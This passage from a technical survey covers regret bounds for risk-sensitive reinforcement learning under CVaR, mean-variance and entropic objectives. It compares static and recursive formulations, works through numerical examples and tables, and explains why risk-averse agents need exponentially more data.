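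Chen's bound matches the lower bound only for very long runs, because it also contains a term of order $SAHK^{1/4}/\tau$. The main term exceeds this one only when K is larger than about $S^2A^2H^4/\tau^2$. With 10 states, 5 actions, 10 steps and $\tau=0.05$, that is ten billion episodes, even before counting constants and logarithms. With fewer episodes, the guarantee still depends on $1/\tau$.

Chen also extends the argument to the general reduction of Wang and colleagues, for any optimistic algorithm whose regret depends on the variance of the shortfall. That result covers only CVaR. For other utilities, comparing the selected budget with a budget of 0 may not show that the variance is small.

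### Large state spaces

The tabular bound is useless when the agent sees camera images or other observations that rarely repeat. But the reduction does not depend on the tabular setting, because any algorithm that provides optimistic values and has bounded regret in the augmented MDP can replace the one above.

Algorithms that learn a model of the transitions need little adjustment, because the rule for updating the budget is already known. Wang and colleagues show this for low-rank MDPs, in which the transition probabilities are inner products of unknown d-dimensional feature vectors and the number of states can be infinite. The existing algorithm Rep-UCB has a total shortfall of order $V_uH^3Ad^2\sqrt K$. This bound covers only the policies Rep-UCB proposes. It does not limit losses during learning, because the algorithm also takes uniformly random actions to collect data.

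In other problems the transitions are too complex to model. In an exogenous block MDP, each observation combines a small part that the agent's actions influence with an arbitrarily large part that they do not, such as the traffic around a delivery robot. Here Wang and colleagues use GOLF, an algorithm that learns values directly and keeps every value function consistent with the data so far. Those value functions now depend on the budget as well, which makes them harder to learn. To limit this, Wang and colleagues assume that the total reward takes values in a finite set $\mathcal B$. The regret is then of order

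$$V_uH\sqrt{|\mathcal B|\,|\mathcal Z|\,A\,K\ln|\mathcal F|},$$

where $\mathcal Z$ is the set of states of the part the agent influences and $\mathcal F$ is the set of candidate value functions. The size of the irrelevant part does not appear, and this was the first risk-sensitive regret bound for such problems. If totals are multiples of 0.01, $\mathcal B$ has 101 elements and raises the bound about tenfold.

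The theorem also requires that applying the Bellman equation to any candidate function gives another candidate. Ordinary reinforcement learning with GOLF needs the same condition. GOLF is computationally inefficient, so the bound gives the amount of data that would suffice but not a practical method.

### Policy optimisation and the simulation

Wang and colleagues also combine the augmented MDP with policy optimisation, which improves a policy in small steps, usually along an estimated gradient. Such methods do not direct the agent towards unfamiliar states, so training episodes start from budgets drawn uniformly from the finite set $\mathcal B$ to teach the policy to act from all of them. The agent then uses the budget $b$ with the highest sum of $b$ and estimated value.

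This version converges to the best policy if the underlying method does, but its regret bound is larger by a factor of $|\mathcal B|$. The factor appears because training controls only the average error over starting budgets, and in the worst case all of the error falls on the one budget that matters. For natural policy gradient with exact values, the total regret is at most of order $|\mathcal B|V_uH$, regardless of the number of training rounds. Wang and colleagues describe their results as the first finite-sample guarantees for gradient-based risk-sensitive learning.

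There is also a guarantee for each round of training. It concerns the quantity

$$\max_{b\in\mathcal B}\{b+V^\pi(s_1,b)\},$$

which never exceeds the OCE the policy achieves from the maximising budget. If the value estimates are accurate, this lower bound cannot fall by much from one round to the next. The OCE itself may still go down.

Wang and colleagues ran both versions on the two-step problem ten times for each score. The table gives their averages and the best possible score, calculated directly from the four policies.

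| Score | Best policy without memory | Best possible | Optimistic algorithm | Policy optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR, $\tau=0.25$ | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| CVaR, $\tau=0.5$ | 1.0 | 1.125 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| Mean-variance, $c=1$ | 0.95 | 1.07 | 1.07 | 1.06 |
| Mean-variance, $c=2$ | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Entropic, $\beta=1$ | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.23 |
| Entropic, $\beta=2$ | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

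Both algorithms come close to the best possible score everywhere, and memory makes no difference for entropic risk, as expected. The advantage of memory for mean-variance is partly due to the formula. The figures 0.95 and 0.5 are the mean minus c times the variance, which differs from the OCE here because the best outcomes of the Markovian policies lie too far above the mean. With the non-decreasing utility that Wang and colleagues define, always gambling scores 1.04 at $c=1$ and 0.75 at $c=2$. Memory still helps, but by 0.03 and 0.07 instead of 0.11 and 0.32.

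They also trained neural networks with three policy optimisation methods for CVaR at 0.25. All three first levelled off near a Markovian policy at around 2,000 steps, then reached 0.75 after about 8,000. The lower peak in the budget calculation, at a score of 0.5, may explain this plateau. Even on this tiny problem, training often diverged when the policy network received the budget as a plain number instead of a separate input for each possible value.

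In longer tasks, the agent also gets no immediate signal about which actions helped, because the augmented MDP gives no reward until the last step. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) spreads the signal over time. For CVaR with non-negative rewards and no discounting, each reward reduces the possible shortfall by its own size or by what is left of the budget, whichever is smaller, so the agent can receive that amount immediately without changing the total. The paper's learning algorithm keeps values on a grid of budgets and updates all of them after every observed transition. It converges if, among other conditions, the agent keeps visiting every state and action.

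## Risk applied at every step: optimistic value iteration

An agent that maximises a recursive OCE does not need the budget that a static OCE requires. Xu and colleagues write the recursive Bellman equation for an episode of H steps as

$$Q_h^*(s,a)=r_h(s,a)+\mathrm{OCE}_u\big(V_{h+1}^*(s')\big),\qquad V_h^*(s)=\max_a Q_h^*(s,a),\qquad V_{H+1}^*=0,$$

where the next state $s'$ is drawn from $P_h(\cdot\mid s,a)$. Rewards are deterministic here, so all the risk lies in the next state.

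Working backwards from the last step is valid because OCEs have two properties. First, adding a sure amount raises an OCE by exactly that amount, so rewards already received shift the scores of all actions equally and the agent can ignore them. Second, OCEs are monotone, so a better continuation from any next state never makes the present state worse. An optimal policy therefore needs only the current state and the step number.

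A scoring rule is time-consistent if, whenever two plans pay the same now and one scores at least as well from the next step on, that plan also scores at least as well today. In *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation*, Ruszczyński and Zhang (2026) recall an earlier theorem in the other direction, which shows that any monotone, time-consistent rule must have the nested form if it scores zero rewards as zero and adds sure amounts at face value. So an agent that must not reverse its own plans has little choice but to apply risk recursively.

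### How one death in 400 can count as certain

*Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Du, Wang and Huang, 2022) compares static and recursive CVaR on a medical example. The paper uses costs, but in terms of rewards, death scores 0, partial recovery 0.6 and a full cure 1. Under one treatment, 5 per cent of patients get worse. Of these, 5 per cent die and the rest recover partially. Among the other patients, 5 per cent recover partially and the rest are cured.

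The overall probability of death is $0.05\times0.05=0.0025$. For static CVaR at level 0.05, the worst 5 per cent of patients are the 0.25 per cent who die and another 4.75 per cent who partially recover, so the score is $0.0475\times0.6/0.05=0.57$. The recursive calculation works backwards from the end. After a bad turn, the worst 5 per cent of outcomes are all deaths, so that state is worth 0. At the start, the worst 5 per cent of next states are all bad turns, so the treatment is also worth 0, the same as one that kills every patient. Given an alternative with a sure result of 0.5, an agent using the static score would choose the treatment and an agent using the recursive score would refuse it.

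Du and colleagues instead compare it with a second treatment, in which each 5 per cent becomes 1 per cent and the middling result is 0.5. Both criteria choose the second treatment. Du and colleagues report that the criteria disagree because they mistakenly give its static score as 0.499. The correct score is 0.8, because fewer than 2 per cent of patients on this treatment fall short of a full cure, and so more than half of the worst 5 per cent of outcomes are still full cures.

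Recursive CVaR is not just static CVaR at a more extreme level. The second treatment has a static score of 0.48 at level $0.05^2$ but a recursive score of 0.8. The scores differ because the recursion also averages over the worst outcomes that follow a good first stage, and these are mild.

### OCE-VI line by line

Xu and colleagues' algorithm, OCE-VI, learns the recursive objective online. (VI stands for value iteration.) The agent knows the rewards, which lie between 0 and 1, but not the transition probabilities, which may differ from step to step. Each episode goes as follows:

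1. The agent estimates each transition probability by its observed frequency, $\hat P_h(s'\mid s,a)=N_h(s,a,s')/N_h(s,a)$, where the N are visit counts.
2. Starting from the last step, it computes an optimistic value for each action it has tried in that state and step:
$$\hat Q_h(s,a)=\min\Big\{r_h(s,a)+\mathrm{OCE}_u\big(\hat V_{h+1}(s')\big)+\mathrm{bonus}_h(s,a),\ H-h+1\Big\},$$
with $s'$ drawn from $\hat P_h$. The ceiling $H-h+1$ is the most that the remaining steps can pay. An action it has never tried gets the ceiling.
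3. In every state it selects the action with the highest $\hat Q_h$, and this highest value becomes $\hat V_h(s)$.
4. It plays the episode with this policy and updates the counts.

Computing the OCE in step 2 requires a search over one number, and an optimal value always lies between 0 and $H-h$. For the utilities in the first section's table, a formula or a short sort replaces the search. An episode therefore takes about as much computation as solving a known MDP.

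The exploration bonus is

$$\mathrm{bonus}_h(s,a)=|u(-(H-h))|\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(SAHK/\delta)}{N_h(s,a)}}.$$

The square root is the usual error of an average, and the multiplier in front is the range of the quantity being averaged. Next-state values lie between 0 and $H-h$, so for a fixed $b$ the utility $u(V-b)$ lies between $u(-b)$ and $u(H-h-b)$. Because $u$ is concave, this interval is widest at $b=H-h$, where it runs from $u(-(H-h))$ to 0.

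### Why a more cautious agent explores more

The table gives the multiplier at the first of ten steps. The last column shows how many times the agent has to try an action before its bonus falls below the ceiling of 10. It assumes 10 states, 5 actions, 10,000 episodes and the $\delta=1/(2KH)$ from the regret proof.

| Score | Multiplier, $h=1$ | Visits needed, relative to the mean | Visits until the bonus is below 10 |
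|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 9 | 1 | 45 |
| Mean-variance, $c=0.5$ | 49.5 | 30 | 1,350 |
| Entropic, $\beta=0.5$ | 178 | 391 | 17,500 |
| CVaR, $\tau=0.05$ | 180 | 400 | 17,900 |

The bonus shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$, so offsetting a multiplier 20 times as large takes 400 times as many visits. For CVaR and entropic risk, 10,000 episodes are not enough to bring any first action below the ceiling, so the algorithm has no basis for choosing among first actions.

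Later in the episode, at step 9, the CVaR multiplier is 20, still 20 times the mean's. The entropic multiplier has dropped to 1.3 because the exponential utility is steep only for large losses.

Xu and colleagues point out that if one utility lies below another everywhere, its bonus is at least as large, so the more risk-averse agent explores more. This is because a steep utility magnifies small errors in the estimated probability of a bad next state, and only more data can reduce those errors. While learning, the agent keeps trying actions that may be dangerous until it has enough evidence against them, so the recursive objective protects users of the learned policy but not anyone exposed to the agent while it learns.

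For iterated CVaR, Du and colleagues had earlier used a bonus proportional to $H/\tau$ at every step, whereas OCE-VI uses $(H-h)/\tau$. *Regret Bounds for Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz Dynamic Risk Measures* (Liang and Luo, 2023) derives a bonus for a much wider class of scores. This bonus is the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz bound on the error in a cumulative distribution function, multiplied by the most the score can change per unit of error. For an OCE, that sensitivity is again $|u(-(H-h))|$.

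### Where the exponential factor enters the proof

The regret proof first shows that, with high probability, $\hat V_h$ is never below $V_h^*$. This optimism step only has to rule out estimates that are too low, so the proof can fix b at its true best value, as when estimating a single OCE. The regret of an episode is then at most $\hat V_1-V_1^\pi$, as with a static OCE. This difference is the amount by which the algorithm overestimates the value of its own policy $\pi$.

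At each step, this overrating has three sources. One is the bonus. Another is the error from using $\hat P_h$ in place of $P_h$. Because $\hat V_{h+1}$ depends on the same data as $\hat P_h$, the proof cannot treat it as fixed and has to bound the error in all S transition probabilities together, which costs a factor $\sqrt S$. What remains is the overrating of the next state, passed back through the OCE:

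$$\mathrm{OCE}_u(\hat V_{h+1})-\mathrm{OCE}_u(V^\pi_{h+1}).$$

If the OCE were a mean, this would be the average overrating at the next step. Xu and colleagues use the fact that a concave function lies below its tangents. Let $b'$ be the best b for $V^\pi_{h+1}$, and let $\Lambda(s')$ be the slope of u at $V^\pi_{h+1}(s')-b'$. Then

$$\mathrm{OCE}_u(\hat V_{h+1})-\mathrm{OCE}_u(V^\pi_{h+1})\;\le\;\sum_{s'}P_h(s'\mid s,a)\,\Lambda(s')\,\big(\hat V_{h+1}(s')-V^\pi_{h+1}(s')\big).$$

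The slopes are never negative and average 1 (at a kink, the proof chooses slopes for which this holds). So $P_h\Lambda$ is a probability distribution that makes bad next states more likely. For CVaR, $\Lambda$ is $1/\tau$ on the worst fraction $\tau$ of next states and 0 on the others. In the medical example, it is 20 for a bad turn and 0 otherwise.

Repeating this from step to step multiplies the slopes. An error at step h counts with weight $\Lambda_2\Lambda_3\cdots\Lambda_h$, but the agent gathers data under the true probabilities, without these weights. A state can therefore matter a great deal and yet appear very rarely in the data. The product of weights averages 1 and cannot exceed the product of the largest slopes, so its mean square cannot exceed that product either. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then puts the square root of the product into the bound:

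$$\mathrm{Regret}(K)\;\lesssim\;S\sqrt{AK}\;\sum_{h=1}^{H}|u(-(H-h))|\sqrt{\prod_{i=1}^{h-1}u'(-(H-i))}.$$

With ten steps, the sum is 45 for the mean, about 12,500 for mean-variance at $c=0.5$, and 5.3 million for CVaR at 0.05. Under the bound, guaranteeing the same average regret as for the mean takes 77,000 times as many episodes for mean-variance and 14 billion times as many for CVaR.

### Upper and lower bounds

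Xu and colleagues also prove a lower bound for every algorithm, using MDPs adapted from risk-neutral theory. The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Score | Regret of OCE-VI, at most | Regret of any algorithm, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | $H^2S\sqrt{AK}$ | $H\sqrt{SAHK}$ |
| Mean-variance | $(1+2cH)^{(H-1)/2}(H^2+cH^3)\,S\sqrt{AK}$ | $(H+\tfrac14cH^2)\sqrt{SAHK}$ |
| CVaR, $\tau\le0.38$ | $\tau^{-(H+1)/2}\,S\sqrt{AK}$ | $H\sqrt{SAHK/\tau}$ |

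The mean-variance bounds were the first for the recursive form of that objective. They concern the OCE with the non-decreasing utility, which does not always equal the mean minus c times the variance. This theorem also gives an exponential upper bound for entropic risk, but other algorithms improve on it.

OCE-VI's regret grows at the best possible rate in K and A, but there is a gap of $\sqrt S$ in its dependence on S. Risk-neutral algorithms avoid this factor by building confidence intervals around the fixed function $V^*$, but Xu and colleagues do not see how to adapt this technique when both the estimated values and their best b are random.

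In H the gap in the table is exponential, which might suggest a loose proof. For CVaR it is the lower bound that is weak. Du and colleagues had already constructed problems in which any algorithm has regret of at least order

$$\sqrt{\frac{AK}{\tau^{H-1}}}.$$

Their lower-bound problems use a chain of states. Each state usually leads to a safe exit and occasionally to the next state in the chain, and the last one offers a choice of actions. CVaR excludes the safe exits, so the value of the starting state depends on the action chosen in the last state. At $\tau=0.05$ and $H=10$, an agent reaches that state on average once in $1/\tau^{H-1}$, or 512 billion, episodes, so it has almost no chance to learn what to do there.

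A rough calculation suggests that exponential growth in regret is also unavoidable for mean-variance. Take $c=0.5$ and a state that leads with equal probability to a poor state and to a better one worth at least 2 more. The best $b$ is 1 above the poor state's value, so the utility's slope is 2 at the poor state and 0 at the better one. The OCE is then the poor state's value plus 0.5, regardless of how much more the better state is worth. In a chain of $n$ such states, where each is the poor successor of the one before, an error in the value at the far end reaches the start undiminished, but the agent gets to the far end in only one episode out of $2^n$ on average. Regret therefore grows at least like $2^{n/2}$, and $n$ can be nearly as large as $H$.

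A simulator removes this obstacle because the learner can sample the rare state directly. Deng, Khan and Zou (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, prove that the number of samples needed is only polynomial in the effective horizon. Mortensen and Talebi obtain bounds in this setting for general OCEs that scale with the square of the utility at the effective horizon.

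### Problems without very rare states

Du and colleagues' upper bound also shows when iterated CVaR is easier. Let $w$ be the smallest positive probability with which any policy reaches any state at any step. Their algorithm, ICVaR-RM, has regret of order

$$\min\left\{\frac{1}{\sqrt w},\ \frac{1}{\sqrt{\tau^{H-1}}}\right\}\cdot\frac{HS\sqrt{HAK}}{\tau}.$$

With $\tau=0.05$ and $H=10$, the second term in the minimum is about 715,000. If every reachable state has a probability of at least 0.001, the first is only 32. A matching dependence on w appears in one of their lower bounds, so the difficulty comes from states that are both rare and decisive. For finding a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best, they bound the number of episodes by

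$$\min\left\{\frac1w,\ \frac{1}{\tau^{H-1}}\right\}\cdot\frac{H^3S^2A}{\varepsilon^2\tau^2},$$

again up to logarithms. This counts episodes rather than regret, so the factor appears without its square root.

ICVaR-RM was tested on a five-step problem with one safe action and four risky ones. The safe action leads to a reward of 0.4 with probability 0.999 and 0 otherwise, and each risky action leads to 1 or 0 with equal probability. A risky action has the higher mean (0.5 against just under 0.4), but the safe one has the higher CVaR at 0.05 (0.39 against 0). Over 10,000 episodes, ICVaR-RM had much lower regret than EULER, which maximises the mean, and RSVI2, which maximises entropic risk. Because those two algorithms optimise different objectives, the comparison is weak evidence of how efficiently ICVaR-RM learns. The bonus in the published pseudocode would also have kept the estimated value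 of every relevant action at the ceiling of 5 for all 10,000 episodes, so the simulations presumably used a smaller one.

### Why the variance argument does not carry over

A variance-based bonus improves the dependence on H for both the mean and static CVaR. Chen could use one for static CVaR because values in the augmented MDP are ordinary expectations.

Under a recursive OCE, a value is not the expected sum of the remaining rewards, and the relevant variance is that of $u(V_{h+1}-b)$. This variance does not satisfy a Bellman equation, so its sum over steps has no known bound. Xu and colleagues describe a variance-based bonus that would preserve optimism, but their analysis would still have to replace each variance with its largest possible value, so the regret bound would stay the same.

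CVaR may allow a small gain at each step. The variance calculation for independent samples bounds the standard deviation at the best $b$ by $(H-h)/\sqrt\tau$, which would reduce the multiplier in the table from 180 to about 40. The product of slopes, which accounts for most of the 5.3 million, would remain.

### Learning the worst path

As $\tau$ falls to zero, CVaR approaches the worst possible outcome and the Bellman equation becomes

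$$Q_h^*(s,a)=r(s,a)+\min_{s'}V_{h+1}^*(s'),$$

where the minimum covers every next state that has positive probability. Du and colleagues call this problem worst-path reinforcement learning. The limit arrives early. If every possible transition has a probability of at least $\tau$, CVaR at $\tau$ already equals the value of the worst next state. Lowering $\tau$ further leaves the problem unchanged, although the bounds with $1/\tau$ keep growing.

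OCE-VI cannot solve this problem, because the worst-case utility is minus infinity for any loss and the bonus would be infinite. Du and colleagues' algorithm, MaxWP, takes the minimum over the next states observed so far and follows the policy that looks best. It needs no bonus, because a next state not yet observed can only make that minimum too high, so the plug-in estimate is already optimistic. If the agent overrates an action, it keeps using the action until it observes the missing state.

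In the two-action example, this again takes 100 plays on average, after which the agent never plays the risky action again. Each play falls short by 98 under the worst-case score, so the expected regret is 9,800, however long the run. In general, MaxWP's regret is at most of order

$$\sum_{s,a}\frac{H\ln(SA/\delta)}{v(s,a)\,p(s,a)},$$

which does not depend on K. Here $p(s,a)$ is the smallest positive transition probability from that state and action, and $v(s,a)$ is the smallest positive probability, over all policies, of visiting the pair during an episode.

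The agent only has to find out which transitions can happen, not estimate their probabilities accurately. But a transition with a probability of one in a million takes a million tries on average to appear, so the constant can be very large. The agent also cannot tell a state it has not yet seen from one that does not exist. Du and colleagues therefore found no rule for when to stop and declare a policy optimal, and left the problem open.

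Deng and colleagues show that the number of samples required with a simulator is of order $SA/p_{\min}$, where $p_{\min}$ is the smallest positive transition probability in the MDP. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) applies this result to agents that plan for the worst transition probabilities within a given Kullback–Leibler divergence of a reference model. Once the permitted divergence reaches $\ln(1/p_{\min})$, all the probability can move to the worst next state, and the robust problem becomes the same as the one Deng and colleagues study.

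### Other scores and larger state spaces

Liang and Luo's analysis covers any score that changes at a bounded rate with the distribution, including spectral risk measures. For general scores they have no counterpart to the tangent argument, so their bound is looser, with the product of slopes in place of its square root. For OCEs, their bonus-based algorithm reduces to OCE-VI and keeps the tighter bound.

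They also prove the first regret bound for recursive risk that grows only logarithmically with K. It is proportional to $\ln K/\Delta_{\min}$, where $\Delta_{\min}$ is the smallest nonzero gap between the best action and another. But the bound also contains the square of a sum of slope products. That square is about $3\times10^{23}$ for CVaR at 0.05 with ten steps, so the $\sqrt K$ bound is smaller for any realistic run. Their other algorithm shifts the estimated transition probabilities towards better states instead of adding a bonus. It has the same worst-case bound but had lower regret in their CVaR simulation.

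For problems with too many states to count visits, Chen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Efficient Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation and Human Feedback*, assume that each transition probability is a weighted sum of d known features, with unknown weights. CVaR is not linear in these weights, but for a fixed b the expected shortfall $\mathbb E[(b-V)_+]$ is. Their algorithm therefore tries values of b on a grid. It learns the weights by regressing observed shortfalls on the features, each time using the b for which its prediction is least certain. The regret is of order

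$$\sqrt{\frac{(d^2H^4+dH^6)K}{\tau^{H+1}}}.$$

This bound does not depend on the number of states, but it still has the exponential factor. The paper also proves a lower bound of order $d\sqrt{K/\tau^{H-1}}$, so no algorithm can avoid that factor in general. Another version learns the rewards from people's comparisons of pairs of trajectories, and its bound has the same dependence on $\tau$.

Ruszczyński and Zhang change the risk measure instead. In terms of rewards, their simplest score is the expected value of the worst of N independently drawn next states, where N is small and fixed. One batch of N draws gives an unbiased estimate of this score, which is not an OCE, whereas the plug-in estimate of an OCE is too high on average. In the two-action example, the risky action scores 8.01 at $N=2$, just above the safe action's 8, but only 7.03 at $N=3$, so three draws are enough to favor the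 safe action.

Their regret bound, for problems described by $d$ features, is of order $d^{3/2}HN^{H-1}\sqrt K$. With $N=2$ and $H=10$, the factor $N^{H-1}$ is 512, far below the 715,000 for CVaR at 0.05, but $N=2$ also corresponds to much milder risk aversion. The method requires $N$ draws from the same state and action, which an agent cannot obtain if it acts only once in each state it visits.

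## Entropic risk: a cost that grows exponentially with the horizon

Without discounting, the static and recursive objectives coincide for entropic risk. The exponential function turns a sum of rewards into a product, and the agent can compute its expectation one step at a time.

Let $V_h^\pi(s)$ be the entropic value of the rewards that policy $\pi$ still has to collect from state s at step h, and let $W_h^\pi(s)=e^{-\beta V_h^\pi(s)}$. If the policy picks action a there, then

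$$W_h^\pi(s)=e^{-\beta r_h(s,a)}\sum_{s'}P_h(s'\mid s,a)\,W_{h+1}^\pi(s'),\qquad W_{H+1}^\pi=1.$$

Fei, Yang and colleagues call this the exponential Bellman equation in *Exponential Bellman Equation and Improved Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Taking logarithms and dividing by $-\beta$ turns it into the recursive Bellman equation of the previous section. A high value means a low W, so the best action minimizes the right-hand side.

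Liang and Luo (2024), in *Bridging Distributional and Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Provable Regret Bounds*, trace the fact that the agent needs no memory of past rewards to the independence property from decision theory. If an agent prefers one distribution of returns to another, then mixing both with the same third distribution, in the same proportions, leaves the preference unchanged. Static CVaR lacks this property, which is why the agent in the two-step problem needed a budget. Essakine and Vernade (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification*, cite a 2023 proof that entropic risk is essentially the only utility-based score with a consistent recursion of this kind. (Most papers on regret give $\beta$ the opposite sign. The formulas below keep a positive $\beta$ for a risk-averse agent.)

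### What discounting changes

With a discount factor, the two objectives differ. Discounting a return R by $\gamma$ before applying entropic risk gives

$$\mathrm{OCE}_\beta(\gamma R)=\gamma\,\mathrm{OCE}_{\gamma\beta}(R),$$

where the subscript is the risk parameter. An agent with a static objective therefore scores the return from the next step on with parameter $\gamma\beta$, the return from the step after that with $\gamma^2\beta$, and so on. It needs a clock but no record of its rewards, and it is almost risk-neutral about the distant future. An agent with a recursive objective applies the full $\beta$ at every step:

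$$V(s)=\max_a\big\{r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathrm{OCE}_\beta(V(s'))\big\}.$$

A larger parameter means a lower score, so the recursive value of a policy is never above its static value.

Suppose $\beta=0.5$, $\gamma=0.95$, and a coin toss 45 steps ahead decides whether the remaining discounted reward is 20 or 0. By then the static objective's risk parameter has fallen to 0.05, so the toss is worth 7.6 in the units of that step. Under the recursive objective, it is worth 1.4. If the alternative is a sure 5, the static agent plans to take the toss, but if it recalculates on arrival with $\beta$ reset to 0.5, it takes the 5. Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, give this kind of inconsistency as one reason for studying the recursive objective.

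### One rare failure

A single gamble is enough to show why entropic risk is expensive to learn. The gamble pays H, except that with probability $p=e^{-\beta H}$ it pays nothing. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[e^{-\beta X}]=p+(1-p)\,e^{-\beta H}=p\,(2-p),$$

and the entropic value is

$$H-\frac{\ln(2-p)}{\beta}\;\approx\;H-\frac{\ln 2}{\beta}.$$

At $\beta=0.5$ and $H=20$, the gamble fails once in 22,026 tries on average. These failures lower the mean by less than 0.001, but they lower the entropic value by 1.39, from 20 to 18.61. An agent maximizing the entropic value should therefore prefer a sure 19. However, if it learns by trying the gamble, it sees only 20s until the first failure, which takes $e^{\beta H}$ tries on average.

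An accurate estimate takes even longer. In n draws, the observed failure rate has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{p/n}$, and a small error in that rate changes the value by $e^{\beta H}/(2\beta)$ times as much. The plug-in estimate therefore has a standard deviation of about

$$\frac{e^{\beta H/2}}{2\beta\sqrt n}.$$

Reducing this to 0.1 takes 2.2 million draws in the example. For the ordinary mean, two draws are enough.

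The same formula predicts how the best possible bounds grow. Reaching accuracy $\varepsilon$ requires on the order of $e^{\beta H}/(\beta\varepsilon)^2$ samples. An agent with $K$ episodes cannot reliably detect differences smaller than about $e^{\beta H/2}/(\beta\sqrt K)$, so its regret should be of order $e^{\beta H/2}\sqrt K/\beta$.

Fei, Yang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* that the entropic value of a total between 0 and $H$ also lies between 0 and $H$, whatever $\beta$ is, so the exponential growth is not an effect of the units. The difficulty depends on the product $\beta H$. Liang and Luo suggest setting $\beta$ in proportion to $1/H$, which removes the exponential factor. With $H=20$ and $\beta=1/H$, a fair coin toss between 0 and 20 has an entropic value of 7.6, compared with a mean of 10. This is moderate risk aversion, which may be enough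 for many tasks.

### Getting the square out of the exponent

The 2020 paper proved the first regret bounds for entropic risk in an MDP with unknown transitions. Its algorithm RSVI averages the observed values of $e^{-\beta(r+V)}$ for each state and action. It then subtracts the exploration bonus, since a lower exponential means a higher value. In simplified form, the regret is at most of order

$$e^{\beta H^2}\cdot\frac{e^{\beta H}-1}{\beta}\,HS\sqrt{AK}.$$

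The paper also gave a lower bound with the factor $e^{\beta H/2}/\beta$, so some exponential growth with the horizon is unavoidable. But in the example, the exponential part is about $10^{91}$ in the upper bound and 148 in the lower bound. The extra factor $e^{\beta H^2}$ stays small only if $\beta$ is at most about $1/H^2$. With $\beta = 1/H^2$, the agent values the fair toss at 9.88, so it is hardly risk-averse.

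The $H^2$ comes from a product of slopes like the one in the previous section. For entropic risk a single slope can be as large as $e^{\beta H}$, and the 2020 proof allowed for growth by this factor at every one of the H steps. The slopes cannot all be that large together, though. Along a path $s_1,s_2,\dots$ the slope at step i is $e^{\beta(V_i(s_i)-r_i-V_{i+1}(s_{i+1}))}$. In the product, the values in between cancel:

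$$\prod_{i=1}^{h}\Lambda_i=\exp\Big(\beta\big[V_1(s_1)-(r_1+\dots+r_h)-V_{h+1}(s_{h+1})\big]\Big)\;\le\;e^{\beta H}.$$

A run can lose no more than the value it started with, however many steps it takes to lose it.

Xu and colleagues' general proof for OCE-VI also bounds the slopes one at a time. For entropic risk, its bound grows roughly like $e^{\beta H^2/4}$, which is about $5\times10^{21}$ in the example.

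The 2021 paper avoids this growth by tracking errors in W instead of V. In the exponential Bellman equation, an error in the next W passes back multiplied by $e^{-\beta r}$, which is at most 1 for a risk-averse agent. The large factor enters only once, when the proof converts W back into a value. Since W can be as small as $e^{-\beta H}$, an error of $\eta$ in W can mean an error of up to about $e^{\beta H}\eta/\beta$ in V. For the new algorithm, RSVI2, the regret is at most of order

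$$\frac{e^{\beta H}-1}{\beta}\,HS\sqrt{AK}.$$

RSVI2 also has a new bonus, proportional to $|1-e^{-\beta(H-h+1)}|\sqrt{S/N}$, where N is the number of visits. Fei and colleagues call it doubly decaying because it shrinks as visits increase and as the episode nears its end. The decay within an episode matters mainly for risk-seeking agents, which have a negative $\beta$. At $\beta=-0.5$, the factor $|1-e^{-\beta(H-h+1)}|$ falls from about 22,000 at the first of 20 steps to 0.65 at the last. At $\beta=0.5$, it stays close to 1 until the last few steps.

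The static and recursive objectives coincide, so the static bound of Wang and colleagues also applies here. Rescaled to totals between 0 and H, it becomes $\frac{e^{\beta H}-1}{\beta}\sqrt{SAHK}$, which has the same exponential factor as RSVI2's bound but better dependence on S and H.

### Storing whole distributions

Liang and Luo use distributional methods to reach the same regret bound as RSVI2. They make these methods optimistic by shifting probability to the highest possible return, as CVaR-UCB does.

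Exact return distributions quickly become too large to store. With 10 states and 10 steps, one distribution can contain a billion different returns. Liang and Luo replace each possible return c with a lottery between the smallest and largest possible returns, choosing the probabilities so that the lottery's entropic value is exactly c. This doesn't change the entropic value of the whole distribution, because the expected exponential of a mixture is the average of the expected exponentials of its parts. The agent then stores only one probability for each state, action and step.

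Liang and Luo also report errors in the proof of the 2020 lower bound, which they repair. Their own lower bound, for large enough K, is of order

$$\frac{e^{|\beta|H/6}-1}{|\beta|}\sqrt{SAHK}.$$

This bound depends on the numbers of states and actions, unlike the 2020 bound, and it approaches the known risk-neutral bound for small $\beta$. However, its exponent is only a third as large as the 2020 bound's, and the theorem covers only risk-seeking agents.

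### The exact exponent

Essakine and Vernade proved upper and lower bounds with the same exponent, for both risk-averse and risk-seeking agents. In their lower-bound problem, the agent decides when to leave a waiting state, passes through a tree of states and picks an action at one of the leaves. Each combination of time, leaf and action is a copy of the rare-failure gamble. Success leads to a state that gives a reward for the rest of the episode, and failure has a probability of about $e^{-\beta H}$. In one of the roughly $SAH$ combinations, failure is slightly less likely, and the agent has to find that combination.

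Let G be the largest total reward that can occur in an episode. The regret of any algorithm on the hardest problems is at least of order

$$\frac{e^{\beta G/2}-e^{-\beta G/2}}{\beta}\sqrt{SAHK},$$

and their own algorithm, Entropic-BPI, matches this up to logarithms and terms that grow more slowly with K. The main term has the exponent that the single gamble predicted.

The improvement comes from a variance-based bonus. This bonus helps here because W is an ordinary expectation, though it does not help for recursive OCEs in general. The variances of W at each step, with weights that depend on the rewards already received, add up to the variance of $e^{-\beta R}$, where R is the total reward. The error in V depends on the relative error in W, so the proof divides this variance by the square of the mean of $e^{-\beta R}$. The ratio is at most about $e^{\beta G}$, and regret grows with its square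 root.

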